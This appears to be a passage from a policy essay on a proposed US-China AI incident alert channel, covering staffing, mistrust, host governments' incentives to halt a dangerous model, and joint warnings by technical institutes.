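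Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), presents the pledge as a major achievement of the trip and doesn't mention the incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

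It matters a lot who answers an AI alert from another country. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. An AI alert that arrives at 3 a.m. should go to a duty officer who can get a model tested that night, which trade negotiators can't do. Tying the channel to trade talks also means that the next tariff dispute could disrupt it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries' leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit.

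Mistrust will limit what each side sends. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives China a good reason to share little. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes competition between the two countries and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles. The proposed system would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, which are the ones each side would most like to hide. Even a government that wants to share can pass on only what it knows. Unless OpenAI had told American officials earlier, they would have had nothing to report through a working channel in July 2026 until the company disclosed the incident publicly.

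### A signal, or an order from the host

Skeptics of an international alarm argue that only the governments that host the developers and data centers can stop a model, so declarations by anyone else are only symbolic. This is mostly true for a closed model. One order from Washington or Beijing does more than many warnings from elsewhere, and a warning that nobody enforces may prompt other countries to impose inconsistent bans that punish the country that reported the problem.

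But a host government has too little incentive to order a halt when most of the harm would fall on other countries. In the earlier example, a halt costing $0.3 billion would prevent half of a $20 billion harm, so it is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 3%. Suppose the host country bears all of the cost but only 10% of the harm. A government that counts only its own losses compares $0.3 billion with half of $2 billion, and won't act until the probability passes 30%. Between 3% and 30%, the host would let the model run even though the world as a whole would be better off if it were halted.

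A shared emergency declaration can help even without enforcement. Other governments can threaten to restrict the developer's products, which gives the host country a reason to prevent harm abroad. Hospitals and cloud companies in other countries can also prepare without waiting for the host to decide. Many countries have no institute that can test a frontier model, so a credible outside judgment would be the only one available to them.

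This benefit depends on the alarm being narrow and believable. A group of technical institutes could publish a joint finding about a model, including the evidence and each institute's estimate, and leave the response to governments. Host governments could agree in advance to reply publicly within three days, saying what they will do and why. They should also agree to warn foreign governments before a shutdown if there is time, and to give hospitals abroad the same chance to switch models as hospitals at home.

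If a developer has published a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do with strong models, the developer's home government has little more power over the model than any other government. Each government can act only against the hosts and users in its own territory, and a shared warning is the quickest way to get all the governments to act.
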